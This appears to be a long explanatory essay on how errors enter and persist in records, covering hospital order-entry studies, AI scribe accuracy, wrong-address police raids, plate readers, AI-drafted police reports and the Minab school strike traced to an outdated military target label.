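The declines in mortality in Seattle were not statistically significant, and only 284 of the patients there were transfers, the group most like Pittsburgh's. The Stanford researchers estimated a 20% decline after adjustment, with a plausible range of 0.8% to 40%. *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality*, from Stanford Children's Health, also acknowledged that other efforts to improve care may have contributed. All three studies compared a hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed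 at the same time could have affected the result.

Much else had changed at the Pittsburgh hospital besides the software. Joseph Carcillo, one of Han's co-authors, described the delays in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). Writing an order on paper took seconds, but entering one for a child arriving in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks. The doctor could not enter another order while a pharmacist was working on one. Previously a nurse could fetch an urgent drug from a cabinet near the bed, but now the order had to go through the computer first. In *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (2006), a letter to the journal, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues pointed to decisions the hospital had made alongside the software. Doctors could not order anything until staff had registered the child, and the hospital had moved its drugs to a central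 pharmacy.

Before Seattle installed its system, managers from the two hospitals worked together to identify what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh. According to a summary of the study by Del Beccaro and colleagues, Seattle prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to obtain emergency drugs outside the system, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* reports that Stanford also learned from hospitals that had already installed the same core software, and that Pittsburgh's staff later found the causes of the rise and reversed it.

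*Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) gathered comments from seven specialists, who considered the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable" because their designs and rollouts differed so much. They seem right, which weakens any claim that order entry by itself kills or saves children. Pittsburgh and Seattle used the same product, so the rollout explains their different results better than the software does.

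If the new system did cause deaths in Pittsburgh, delay is the most likely reason. That would make them evidence of the harm that can result when bedside staff can no longer act before the record is complete. They are poor evidence that errors moved into data entry, because an order that is correct but late is not an upstream error.

### AI scribes and the orders they draft

In all these studies, a clinician entered the order. An AI scribe is software that records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts the clinical note. KFF Health News describes a typical visit in which the patient agrees to the recording, a phone picks up the conversation, the software leaves out the small talk, and the doctor later reviews and signs the note.

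Some AI scribes now draft orders too. Abridge (2025), which makes one, announced a feature that drafts outpatient orders from the conversation between doctor and patient. In February 2026, Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records in the United States, released AI Charting, which uses that conversation to draft the note and queue orders.

Turning speech into orders takes some interpretation. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a doctor tells a patient with heart failure that he wants to put him on 40 mg of Lasix a day, and asks for a blood test in a month or so. Both are orders. The doctor also suggests that they "continue with omeprazole", a drug the patient already takes, but the task's rules don't count this as a new order. A system that included it could create a duplicate.

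Six teams tested their systems on 100 consultations containing 255 orders. The best system scored 81.8, where 100 means it missed no orders and invented none. It used GPT-4, an old model by late 2026, so the score is a poor guide to current products. Even the medically trained annotators who prepared the reference answers did not always agree.

A more recent paper, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested three scribes already on sale. The scribes wrote 565 notes from 142 consultations, most of them recorded and some invented for the test. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, two models from different companies tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. By this standard, 31.3% of notes contained at least one error. Some errors involved names, sexes or dates that a scribe linked to a patient record might not have had to guess. Without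 those errors, the figure was 24.8%.

Errors about allergies and medication were the largest group. One note recorded half a dose of paracetamol instead of a full dose. In others, ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, and the skin cream Cetraben became the antihistamine cetirizine. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could have led a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Notes of telephone calls from two of the products included physical examinations.

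The notes also contained errors in orders and plans. One note listed a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to arrange it. When a doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, the note listed both as prescriptions.

The 31.3% depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers judged. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of the strict one, the share of candidate errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Across the standards they tried, between 28% and 97% of sampled notes were judged to contain an error. Clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 accepted errors, but they also thought all 13 rejected candidates they saw were real errors. The strict count is therefore probably too low, at least for minor errors.

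Doctors found fewer problems when they judged notes of their own visits. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors tried an AI scribe in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of its drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reported omissions in 18% of these drafts and invented information in 11.5%. The doctors judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft incorrectly recorded that a patient had diabetes, and another included an incorrect instruction to continue the current dose of metformin. The scribe produced 7,545 notes during the trial, so if the sample was typical, about 400 contained a potentially serious error before review.

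The two studies agree fairly well on omissions, which Fox and colleagues found in 15.4% of notes. Omissions are probably the harder type to catch. The health informatics researcher Maxim Topaz told The Hospitalist that a note with something missing still reads coherently. He added that a scribe can document only what someone says aloud, so the draft will omit a swelling that the doctor feels but does not mention.

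People make mistakes in notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe company that found invented information in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' own notes for the same visits. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human-Generated Visit Notes* (2026) describes an independent comparison in which 30 raters scored notes on five standard cases and gave lower scores to 11 AI scribes than to 18 people.

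### Review, and how a false line spreads

The main safeguard is the doctor who signs the draft. This doctor took part in the appointment, so reading the draft can be a reality check as well as a match check. A doctor who remembers speaking to the patient by telephone knows that there was no examination, even if the note records one. But the check depends on the doctor's memory and on reading closely enough to notice a plausible mistake. Bainbridge's doubts about people monitoring machines apply here too, since most lines in most drafts are correct.

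At Davis, doctors left 14.9% of the notes with available data unedited. This alone does not show carelessness, because they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed. The differences between doctors are more worrying, since one changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%. Some of this must be a matter of style, but a gap this wide makes it unlikely that all the doctors reviewed their drafts with equal care. They were also volunteers who knew they were testing a new product.

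Neither study measured how often doctors catch errors before signing a note. Taylor and colleagues asked how serious an error would be if it stayed in the note, and Fox and colleagues had no doctors sign the notes. The number of false lines that remain in signed notes is therefore still unknown.

A false line that gets through can spread by copy-forward, in which a clinician starts a new note from the text of an older one and changes only what is different. This saves typing and keeps the history together. But suppose a doctor signs the note with the invented aspirin allergy, and a colleague copies the history into the next note and signs that. A third doctor who finds the allergy in two notes signed by different people may take the second as confirmation of the first, although both come from the same inaudible answer. The copy's new date and signature make that source harder to see.

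If the patient then mentions that he takes aspirin without trouble, the third doctor can leave the allergy out of today's note. But it will remain in the two older notes and in any allergy list that someone filled in from them. Write-back would mean correcting all of these.

AI products can now reuse old text without anyone copying and pasting. In 2025 Abridge announced an update that would add data from earlier notes to its hospital progress notes. Epic's Insights feature summarises the patient's whole chart before a visit, and clinicians use it more than 16 million times a month. Such a summary could help a doctor notice that two notes contradict each other, but it could also repeat the false allergy without the context that might have raised doubts. Neither company's announcement includes a figure for how often this happens.

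### Has data entry itself been automated?

Automation has largely changed the doctor's role in clinical notes from writing to editing, because software now writes the first draft. Orders are only partly automated, since AI Charting suggests them but a clinician decides whether to approve them. This still prevents some errors, because a doctor who approves a queued order doesn't choose the drug, dose and schedule from menus and so can't click on the wrong line.

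Using a scribe can replace wrong clicks with other mistakes. A doctor ordering from a menu may choose the drug next to the right one or accept a default dose. A scribe may instead choose a drug that sounds similar, as with Cetraben and cetirizine, or its model may fill a gap in the recording with a likely value. These errors begin with the microphone or the model, one stage earlier than the typing errors in Philadelphia. Whether patients are better or worse off depends on how many of these errors there are compared with the old ones, and on how many the doctor catches. None of the scribe studies compared spoken orders with typed ones.

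Some developers are trying to restore the pharmacist's query in software. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a model that uses the visit transcript and draft orders to generate the one question for the clinician that would improve the orders most. The model's instructions classify phrases such as "water pill" and "a scan of the lower area" as incomplete, and require a medication order to include a drug name, a dose, and a frequency or route. This should catch many vague or missing orders while the doctor still remembers the visit. It will not help if the doctor said 14 mg and the transcript has 40 mg, because an order for 40 mg of a named drug once a day counts as complete.

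## How a wrong address spreads through police records and survives correction

A false address in a police database can become attached to any number of suspects, while a false allergy in a hospital chart endangers one patient. The error harms whoever lives at the address, who cannot see the record and usually does not know it exists.

### The Martins of Brooklyn

In 2002 the New York Police Department tested a computer system for tracking crime complaints and other internal records, which staff had until then tracked by hand. As part of the test data, someone used the real address of Walter and Rose Martin, a couple in their seventies in Marine Park, Brooklyn. Over the next eight years officers came to the house about 50 times looking for people the Martins had never met.

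In the fullest account, the Associated Press story *Cops apologize for repeated raids on elderly couple’s home* in The Herald, deputy police commissioner Paul Browne calls the test data "random material" and says most of the visits took place in 2006 and 2007. According to NBC New York's *Top Cop Offers “Mea Culpa” to Elderly Couple for 50 Raids*, the officers came from precincts all over the city, sometimes three times in a week, and were looking for a different suspect nearly every time.

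Officers banged on the doors, and the Martins explained that the police had the wrong address. Headlines called these visits raids, which is too strong. Walter Martin found the officers respectful, 6abc reported, but the visits still raised his blood pressure. His wife feared that she or Walter would have a heart attack if the police ever came with a no-knock warrant, which allows officers to break in without warning.

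After Rose Martin wrote to the police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, in 2007, the department traced the problem to the test and deleted the address, but it missed some files. Browne later said that the address had "ended up migrating" to complaint forms and warrant information. In *Computer "Glitch" Leads to Elderly Couple Being Harassed Over 50 Times*, Charette counts this as the second failed purge, because someone should have removed the address when the test ended.

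On Tuesday 16 March 2010 officers pounded on the front and back doors again, and the New York Daily News reported the visit. By Friday Kelly had come to the house with a cheesecake to apologise. The Register's *Computer glitch prompts 50 raids on elderly couple's home* (2010) reported that the mayor had apologised too. The department searched its records again and put an alert on the address.

The figure of 50 seems to be the Martins' own estimate. An earlier version of the Associated Press story, The Herald's *NYC police*, gives the period of the visits as "at least four years" instead of eight. Nobody has explained why the testers picked this house.

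### Why the officers' discovery did not spread

On each visit to the Martins' home, the officers met an elderly couple and left. They caught the error every time before it could lead to a wrongful arrest, but never in time to prevent the visit, because they could discover it only by going to the door.

The officers' findings did not reach the next patrol. A warrant concerns a person, so a detective who had failed to find a robbery suspect in Marine Park would naturally note that this suspect did not live there. The next team would open a different suspect's file, which listed the same address with no warning. Whether any of the officers made such notes is unknown, but the notes would have done little good, because each would have corrected only one suspect's file and left the address of the house in the others.

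To correct the address fully, someone had to find every copy. Suppose, for illustration, that by 2007 the address was in 20 files, and that the purge had an independent 95% chance of removing it from each. The chance of removing it from all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and on average one copy survives. Even at 99% per file, the purge misses at least one copy nearly one time in five. A single surviving copy may be enough to restore the error if a clerk or a program later uses that file to fill in another.

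The copies were probably also hard to recognise. Someone who knew about the test could look for the test address in the original system, but on a complaint form it looked like any other address. It had lost its provenance, the record of who entered it, when, and from what source.

Some copies may have spread outside the police department. When the Daily News ran its own computer search, it found 15 other people listed as living with the Martins, who knew none of them. It is unclear whether those listings came from police data. Either way, a careful detective who checked the address in a second database could have found what looked like confirmation.

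The 2010 alert applies to the address itself, so it can work without police finding every copy of the error. A forgotten file can do no harm as long as the officers who use it also see the alert. Browne told the Associated Press that the alert barred officers from questioning the Martins, while NBC New York reported that officers had to double-check the address first. The double-check is the better design, since a ban would also stop officers from acting on a correct record if a wanted person ever did move in. Either version protects only one house. Rose Martin called the remedy "too simple a correction" and asked for an official letter confirming it, which would at least have given her something to show the next officers.

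The Martins' case only partly fits the thesis that automation moves errors upstream. The switch from manual work to a computer created a new upstream error, as the web form did in the electricity example. But officers still went to the door, and each time their judgment stopped the police from acting any further on the record, though it did not correct the record itself.

### A form with a space for the correction

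Early on 28 June 2014, police officers in north-east Washington, DC, knocked at a house and woke a mother and her adult son. The officers had a warrant for someone listed at that address. The residents said that the person did not live there and that another officer had come looking for the same person about two years earlier. The officers checked their identification, apologised and left.

The D.C. Police Complaints Board's *Ensuring the Accuracy of Address Information in Warrants Executed by MPD Officers* (2015) describes the form police kept for each warrant, on which officers had to record their visits, any checks for a change of address, and the reason if they could not serve the warrant. The board concluded that the police could easily have prevented the second visit by noting on the form after the first visit that the wanted person did not live there, and then removing the address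 from their files.

This correction should have been much easier than the one in Brooklyn because it concerned one wanted person and one address, and the form had a space for it. The police order governing the forms dated from October 1986, so automation had little to do with the failure. An officer who finds nobody at home has good reason to move on to the next warrant, and the note helps a stranger whom police might otherwise visit two years later. *Arizona v. Evans* and *Herring v. United States* involved a similar failure, in which warrants that officials had withdrawn stayed active in the files.

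The board recommended that the police make the missing note, delete the address and, in general, confirm that they have the latest address before they serve a warrant. The department responded that it was building an online process for updating warrant information. That would make a correction quicker to enter, but officers would still have to enter it and the department would have to find any copies of the address.

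### Old lists and unverified tips

Nashville police were using an address that had once been correct when they went looking for a 16-year-old in connection with some vehicle burglaries on 18 August 2020. *Tennessee Cops Raid Wrong Home, Point Guns at Naked Woman* (Davis, 2020) describes how they broke down Azaria Hines's door less than 30 seconds after shouting a warning. Hines, who had been asleep after a late shift and was naked, called out to the officers to wait. They came in with guns drawn, stopped her from reaching for a shirt, and sent her three-year-old nephew and 15-year-old cousin outside. Several minutes later they told her they had the wrong home.

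Hines had lived in the flat for six months and had no connection with the teenager. The police had taken the address from data held by the city's housing agency, which had provided no updates on residents since 2018 because of privacy concerns. The agency had a good reason to stop sharing, but the police could still use the old entries, which became wrong as tenants moved out. Deleting the old data would have protected privacy better, and it would also have protected Hines. A date beside each address would have helped too, since a two-year-old entry for a rented flat clearly needs checking.

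A record of a suspect's whereabouts can also become outdated. *Georgia Botched Raid*, from the non-profit law firm Institute for Justice, describes more than a dozen armed officers storming Cathy George's apartment in search of a fugitive who had no connection to her and was already in custody.

The way officers enter a home affects whether anyone there can correct them. In Brooklyn and Washington the police knocked, and a short conversation was enough to correct the error. Hines tried to have the same conversation through a door that officers were breaking down. That left almost no chance of catching the error before it did harm, even though nobody had automated the job or removed a person from it.

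An unverified tip can put a wrong address into a warrant. On 21 February 2019 Chicago police broke into the home of Anjanette Young, a social worker, who had just come back from work and was undressed. They handcuffed her naked while she told them dozens of times that they had the wrong place. An informant had told the police that a man with an illegal gun lived at her address, and they had not independently confirmed it. The judge who approved the warrant relied on the same tip for the address. The man lived next door and was wearing an electronic monitoring device, so another agency already had the means to locate him. In December 2021 the city agreed to pay Young $2.9 million.

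Under the New York case *People v. Cabral*, officers with a warrant whose address is months old cannot assume that the suspect still lives there. They have to verify the address on the day, before they act on it. New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board cited this rule in the case of an officer who, according to the complaint, entered a woman's flat in the Bronx five times between January and August 2022 while looking for her child's father.

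The officer had found the flat's address in TLO, a commercial database he used to look up mailing addresses. The man's warrant listed a different address. The woman told investigators that the man had never lived with her. The officer said that security guards in the lobby told him the man came and went and sometimes stayed the night, and that they later rang him when the man was in the building. The building's manager remembered one visit differently. He recalled that the officer showed him a warrant and called the flat the man's last known address, but didn't mention a call from a guard.

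It is hard to say whether this record was wrong. A man can visit his children, receive post and sometimes sleep at a flat without living there, but a database may have only one field for all of this. If the manager remembers correctly, the description of the address also became more definite as it was passed along. It was a mailing address in a search result and a last known address by the time it reached the front desk.

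### When the record is right and the team goes to the wrong house

Better records would not have prevented one of the best-known American wrong-house raids of recent years. Before dawn on 18 October 2017, an FBI team set out to search 3741 Landau Lane, in the Atlanta area, for a suspected gang member. The team instead broke into 3756 Denville Trace, the home of Curtrina Martin, her partner Toi Cliatt and her seven-year-old son. The agents set off a stun grenade, pulled Cliatt out of a closet, handcuffed him, and held Martin at gunpoint.

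The team realised its mistake when Cliatt gave his address and an agent saw it on a letter. They then raided the right house. The team's leader, Lawrence Guerra, came back afterwards to apologise. He later blamed his personal GPS device, which he had thrown away. The appeals court noted that he had not explained why, and that three houses and a cross street lay between the two homes (Manins, 2026, *Atlanta family's landmark case against FBI revived by federal judges*).

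The warrant had the right address, so this was an execution error that a match check would have caught. The family's lawyers at the Institute for Justice point out that both houses had their numbers on their mailboxes. They also write that the team used a black Camaro as a landmark, although neither the suspect nor his associates drove one.

The same lawyers, however, say that Guerra typed 3731 Landau Lane into the GPS, which is ten numbers away from the target. That may be a misprint, but if it is correct, Guerra made a small data-entry error before the raid. Nobody can now establish whether it mattered, because the device is gone. Even so, a GPS error would explain only why the team went to the wrong street. Someone still had to look at the number on the mailbox, and the warrant had the correct one.

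The family sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim compensation from the US government for harm done by its employees. One of the act's 13 exceptions protects decisions that involve an official's judgment or choice. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled that this "discretionary-function exception" covered how Guerra had prepared for the raid. It rejected the family's other claims, reasoning that federal law overrides state law when an agent's conduct serves federal policy and reasonably complies with federal law.

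On 12 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that decision. Howe explains in *Supreme Court allows family’s suit against government for “wrong house” raid* that this was only a partial victory for the family. The justices rejected the argument that federal law barred the claims. But they also held that the appeals court was wrong to assume that a provision allowing suits over assaults and false arrests by federal officers overrides the discretionary-function exception. The lower court therefore had to decide whether the exception protected the government from all the claims. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, doubted that the exception, which covers policy judgments, applied to a failure to check a house number.

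On 7 October 2026, a three-judge panel of the Eleventh Circuit ruled again, holding that the court's own precedents barred the claims against the government. The panel called those precedents "a mess" and encouraged the full court to reconsider them. It also reversed a 2022 decision giving Guerra immunity, saying a jury could find that he had not made reasonable efforts to avoid the mistake (ABC News, *Appeals court says family cannot take the government to trial*, 2026). By late November the court was considering whether all its judges should rehear the claims against the government, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Martin v. United States*.

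In Atlanta, a reasonable effort to check the address could have been as simple as reading a mailbox. In Nashville, the officers could have read every number in the building without finding the error, because the number they had matched.

### How often wrong-address raids happen

Nobody seems to keep a national count of such mistakes in the United States. Reason magazine (2025) calls them "disturbingly common", which may well be true, but lawsuits and news stories cannot show how often they happen.

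Wrong-address visits and raids are hard to count from the records. The residents in Washington accused no officer of misconduct, so the complaints office had no jurisdiction and passed the matter to the police. A count of misconduct findings would leave their case out. The Atlanta team then raided the right house, so a log of warrants served could show that day as a success. The Martins' case could count as one error or as 50. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of visits and raids that went to the correct address.

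Press coverage further skews the published cases toward violent raids, because reporters cover a broken door or a naked woman in handcuffs but usually not an apology on the doorstep. The true number of wrong addresses is surely much higher than the number of published cases. The published cases also cannot show whether bad records or bad navigation send more officers to the wrong door, because both kinds of case reach the public through the same few lawsuits and news stories. Any claim that police errors have moved upstream over time rests on examples.

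### Scoring how likely an address is to be right

Some newer software attaches a probability to each address. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses an app called ELITE, made by the data company Palantir. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported in January 2026, from internal documents and sworn testimony, that the app maps possible deportation targets, opens a dossier on each, and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. The addresses come from sources including the Department of Health and Human Services and, according to Fortune (2026), Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said every deportation officer had the app on a work phone by September.

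In principle, a score is an improvement. The officers who went to the Martins' house had an address with no sign of doubt attached, and a low score might have made them look further. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes an ICE official's testimony that officers use the scores this way and don't go to a house with one pin if the chance that the person lives there is "like 10 percent". But the official added that they would go to a place with more pins instead.

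That preference can cancel the benefit. Suppose a block has 40 flats, each with one pin and a score of 10%. If the scores are accurate and independent, the chance that at least one person lives where the map shows them is 98.5% (1 − 0.9⁴⁰), so the building looks promising to officers. An officer who would rightly ignore any one of these addresses may end up knocking on all of them, even though 36 of the 40 pins are wrong on average.

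A score can also be too high because its sources are not independent. Suppose a database is four times as likely to list an address for someone who lives there as for someone who doesn't, and the odds that the person lives there start even. Three independent listings raise those odds to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), a 98% probability. If two of the databases copied the third, the true odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. Software that only counted agreeing sources would have made this mistake with any copies of the Martins' address. It is unknown whether ELITE guards against this.

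So is its accuracy, according to *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026). The paper reports that the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, describes the product as "normalized address data" and does not classify it as high-impact AI, a label that would bring stricter risk management. Normalising an address usually means putting it into a standard form, so that "St" and "Street" count as the same word. An address can be normalised correctly even if the person moved out three years ago.

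Federal law has something like write-back for this type of data. Agencies that run a matching programme must notify the people concerned and let them verify the information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no clear sign that anyone listed in ELITE had received such notice, though they are unsure whether the law covers the app. *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) reports plans to move enriched voter data into ELITE. If a voter file contains an old address, a correction made at the election office would then also need to be made in ELITE.

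### Plate readers

An automatic plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each number plate into text and compares the text with a list of wanted vehicles. The record that triggers a stop is only a fraction of a second old and no clerk has typed it, but it can still be wrong. In San Francisco in March 2009, a plate reader mistook a 3 on the plate of Denise Green's Lexus for a 7, which produced the number of a stolen truck. It was late in the evening and the photograph was blurred, so the officers in the camera car asked a dispatcher to check the number, and the dispatcher confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle.

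The dispatcher had checked the misread number, so the confirmation was accurate for that number but did not apply to Green's car. Another officer stopped Green without comparing her plate with the number in the alert, though a look at the plate would have revealed the mismatch. Police held her at gunpoint and handcuffed her. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court allowed her lawsuit to go ahead.

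A plate reader can also read a number correctly but match it to the wrong vehicle's record. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, drew their guns on Brittney Gilliam and four children after an alert for a stolen vehicle. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number as Gilliam's Colorado car.

Rare errors add up because the cameras read so many plates. Suppose they make a million readings in a month, and 99% are correct. If one in 50,000 cars is on the list, the police get about 20 true alerts. If one in 1,000 of the 10,000 misread numbers happens to match an entry, they also get 10 false ones. A third of the alerts are then false, despite the 99% accuracy. An officer who has heard about the 99% may feel little need to check the plate.

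### Police reports drafted by AI

Much of what enters a police database begins as an officer's written report. Since 2024, Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, has sold Draft One, which writes a first draft of the report from the camera's audio. The officer then edits and signs it. Like medical scribes, the software can mishear a word, and house numbers are easy to get wrong.

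Report-writing software being tested by police in Heber City, Utah, produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because a Disney film had been playing in the background. No officer would sign that report, but one might well sign a report that gave an address as 40 Mill Road instead of 14 Mill Road. The wrong address could then pass into a warrant application with the officer's authority behind it.

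To trace such an error, an investigator would want to compare the recording, the first draft and the signed report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not keep its first drafts. The recording can show that the number in the signed report is wrong, but without the draft nobody can tell whether the software transcribed it wrongly or the officer changed it. This matters for prevention because a transcription error may recur in other officers' reports, while a typing slip probably won't.

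California's Senate Bill 524, passed in October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a police report written with AI to disclose that fact and carry the officer's signature. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it used. This should make a wrong address much easier to trace to its source. The law does not require anyone to correct warrants and database entries that already contain the address. That would take rules requiring police to re-validate old database entries.

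## How a true record becomes false: the Minab school strike

Reviewing an old entry helps only if someone compares it with the place it describes. The US military's entry for a building in Minab, a town in south-eastern Iran, described it as a naval facility. This had once been correct, but the building had since become the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school. The military reviewed the entry several times without changing it. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US missile strike destroyed the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

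The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its report. Satellite images show how the building changed, but most of what outsiders know about the targeting comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Lawmakers quoted in Cohen's July CNN story, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said that a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that runs the war, submitted a first version of the full report in April. Central Command then kept it. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.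 On 20 October Hegseth said that the inquiry was continuing and that he would publish the results when the time came, according to *Хегсет* (2026) from the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. In June he said he didn't think the United States had done it, and in July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause.

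### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 157 to 182. The most careful count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports Airwars' results, and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives NPR's early figure.

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them |
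|---|---|---|
| Airwars, from names it verified | 157 | 123 |
| NPR | at least 165 | not given |
| Iranian state media, according to the Associated Press | 168 | not given |
| Iranian officials, according to The New York Times | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 182 | 168 |

One account gives 168 as the total killed, and another gives it as the number of children killed, so one of them has probably confused the two. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. All the children it identified were 13 or younger. The 34 adults included 26 school staff and five parents who each also lost at least one child. Bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, and the teachers had phoned parents to collect their children early.

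### From naval base to school

The school building used to be part of a Revolutionary Guards navy base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022, new walls in the compound cut off what is now a medical clinic.

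In 2019 an American analyst noticed the school. The analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that the discovery never became widely enough known among intelligence and military staffs.

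The analyst's note was about the building itself, not just one suspect as in the Martins' case. But the people developing targets did not use the system that held the note, so although it was correct, it did no good.

When the war began, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, gave Central Command data that labelled the school a military target. Officers at Central Command used this data to create the coordinates for the strike. The missile was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was using in the war.

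The strike was accurate. A New York Times analysis reposted by the Lemkin Institute found precision hits on the school and at least six Guards buildings. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, judged all of them "picture perfect". Unlike the Atlanta raid, where the record was correct and the execution was wrong, the Minab strike was carried out correctly from an incorrect record, so comparing the crater with the coordinates would have shown a success.

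Satellite images show the fence, the playground and the damage, and the newspapers that examined the images largely agree. Reports about the 2019 note, the later reviews and the origin of the coordinates rely on anonymous officials and people briefed about the inquiry. Several news organisations have reported the main points separately, which makes them more credible, although some officials may have spoken to more than one reporter.

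### How quickly labels go out of date

Suppose that a share λ of all the sites in a database changes use each year, and that nobody updates the labels. After t years, the share still correctly labelled is:

e^(−λt)

If λ is 2%, about 98% of the correct labels stay correct each year, so after seven years 0.98⁷, or roughly 87%, are still correct. The exponential is the same calculation for changes that occur throughout the year instead of all at once. The rates below are illustrative because the true rate for military sites in Iran is unknown.

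| Years since anyone looked at the site | Wrong labels if 0.5% change a year | Wrong labels if 2% change a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 7 | 3.4% | 13% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 18% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 33% |

The longer periods are realistic. The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

In the formula, an entry's age is the time since someone last looked at the site, even if someone has reviewed the file since. If an officer in 2024 confirms an entry by checking it against a picture from 2019, the entry is seven years old in 2026. At 2% a year, an average of 1% of the labels are wrong at any time if analysts inspect every site once a year and correct what they find. If they inspect every seven years, the average is 6.7%.

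Most of these wrong labels would not lead to a child's death. A strike on a disused depot wastes a missile but may hit an empty building. A list of 1,000 targets with seven-year-old labels would have about 131 wrong entries. If one in 20 of the sites that change use becomes a school, a clinic or housing, six or seven of those entries would be civilian sites.

The formula also assumes that all sites change at the same rate, but a runway is likely to keep its function longer than a spare building on the edge of a base. Suppose half the sites never change and the other half change at 4% a year. After seven years 12% of the labels are wrong, almost the same as before, but all the errors are in the half that changes, where nearly one label in four is wrong. A planner who knew which sites were in that half could check only those.

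The Minab label became false with age, but age does not explain why it went uncorrected. The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. By then the fence had stood for at least three years, and a 2018 satellite picture already showed a football pitch and playground markings. If the reported age is right, the planners did not need a newer picture, because the old one would already have shown a school to anyone who checked it for one, as an analyst did in 2019.

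### The database behind the target list

The official record was in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), a 1980s system that DIA uses to store information about foreign armed forces and infrastructure. *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined MIDB and its planned successor. It found that MIDB could no longer meet the demand for information and relied heavily on people to update its records by hand. MIDB also fed hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operational systems, including those for targeting. A wrong label in MIDB, or its correction, could therefore reach a great many users.

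Making that correction was harder than using the data, because the policies of the time let only certain parts of the defence establishment create or update records in a given subject area. GAO calls these "producers" and distinguishes them from "contributors", who supply source material. It lists the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which examines satellite imagery, as a contributor. Someone could therefore see from an image that a record was wrong but have no right to change it. The 2019 analyst's workplace is not public, so it is uncertain whether this rule kept the note out of MIDB.

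In 2018 DIA began developing a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS. It was meant to take in data automatically, detect anomalies and include publicly available information, which MIDB lacked. Such information might have mattered in Minab, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. In 2020 MARS was still an experimental demonstration, with the first of its five modules released that May. By 2026 it was years behind schedule.

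The delay also affected the old database. DIA planned to run the two systems side by side and make only limited software improvements to MIDB in the meantime. This was a sensible way to avoid paying twice, but it depended on the replacement arriving soon. Instead, the military went to war with records from a system it had decided not to spend much more money on.

MARS could bring errors of its own. DIA wanted to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update a record, which would have given the 2019 analyst an obvious place to put the note. But open access would also make it easier to enter something false, and GAO said it was unclear how the agency would check the quality of so many entries quickly enough.

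GAO's only recommendation was that DIA plan properly for consulting the system's future users. GAO's website marks it as implemented because DIA issued such a plan in June 2021. That status doesn't show that anyone had dealt with the ageing records.

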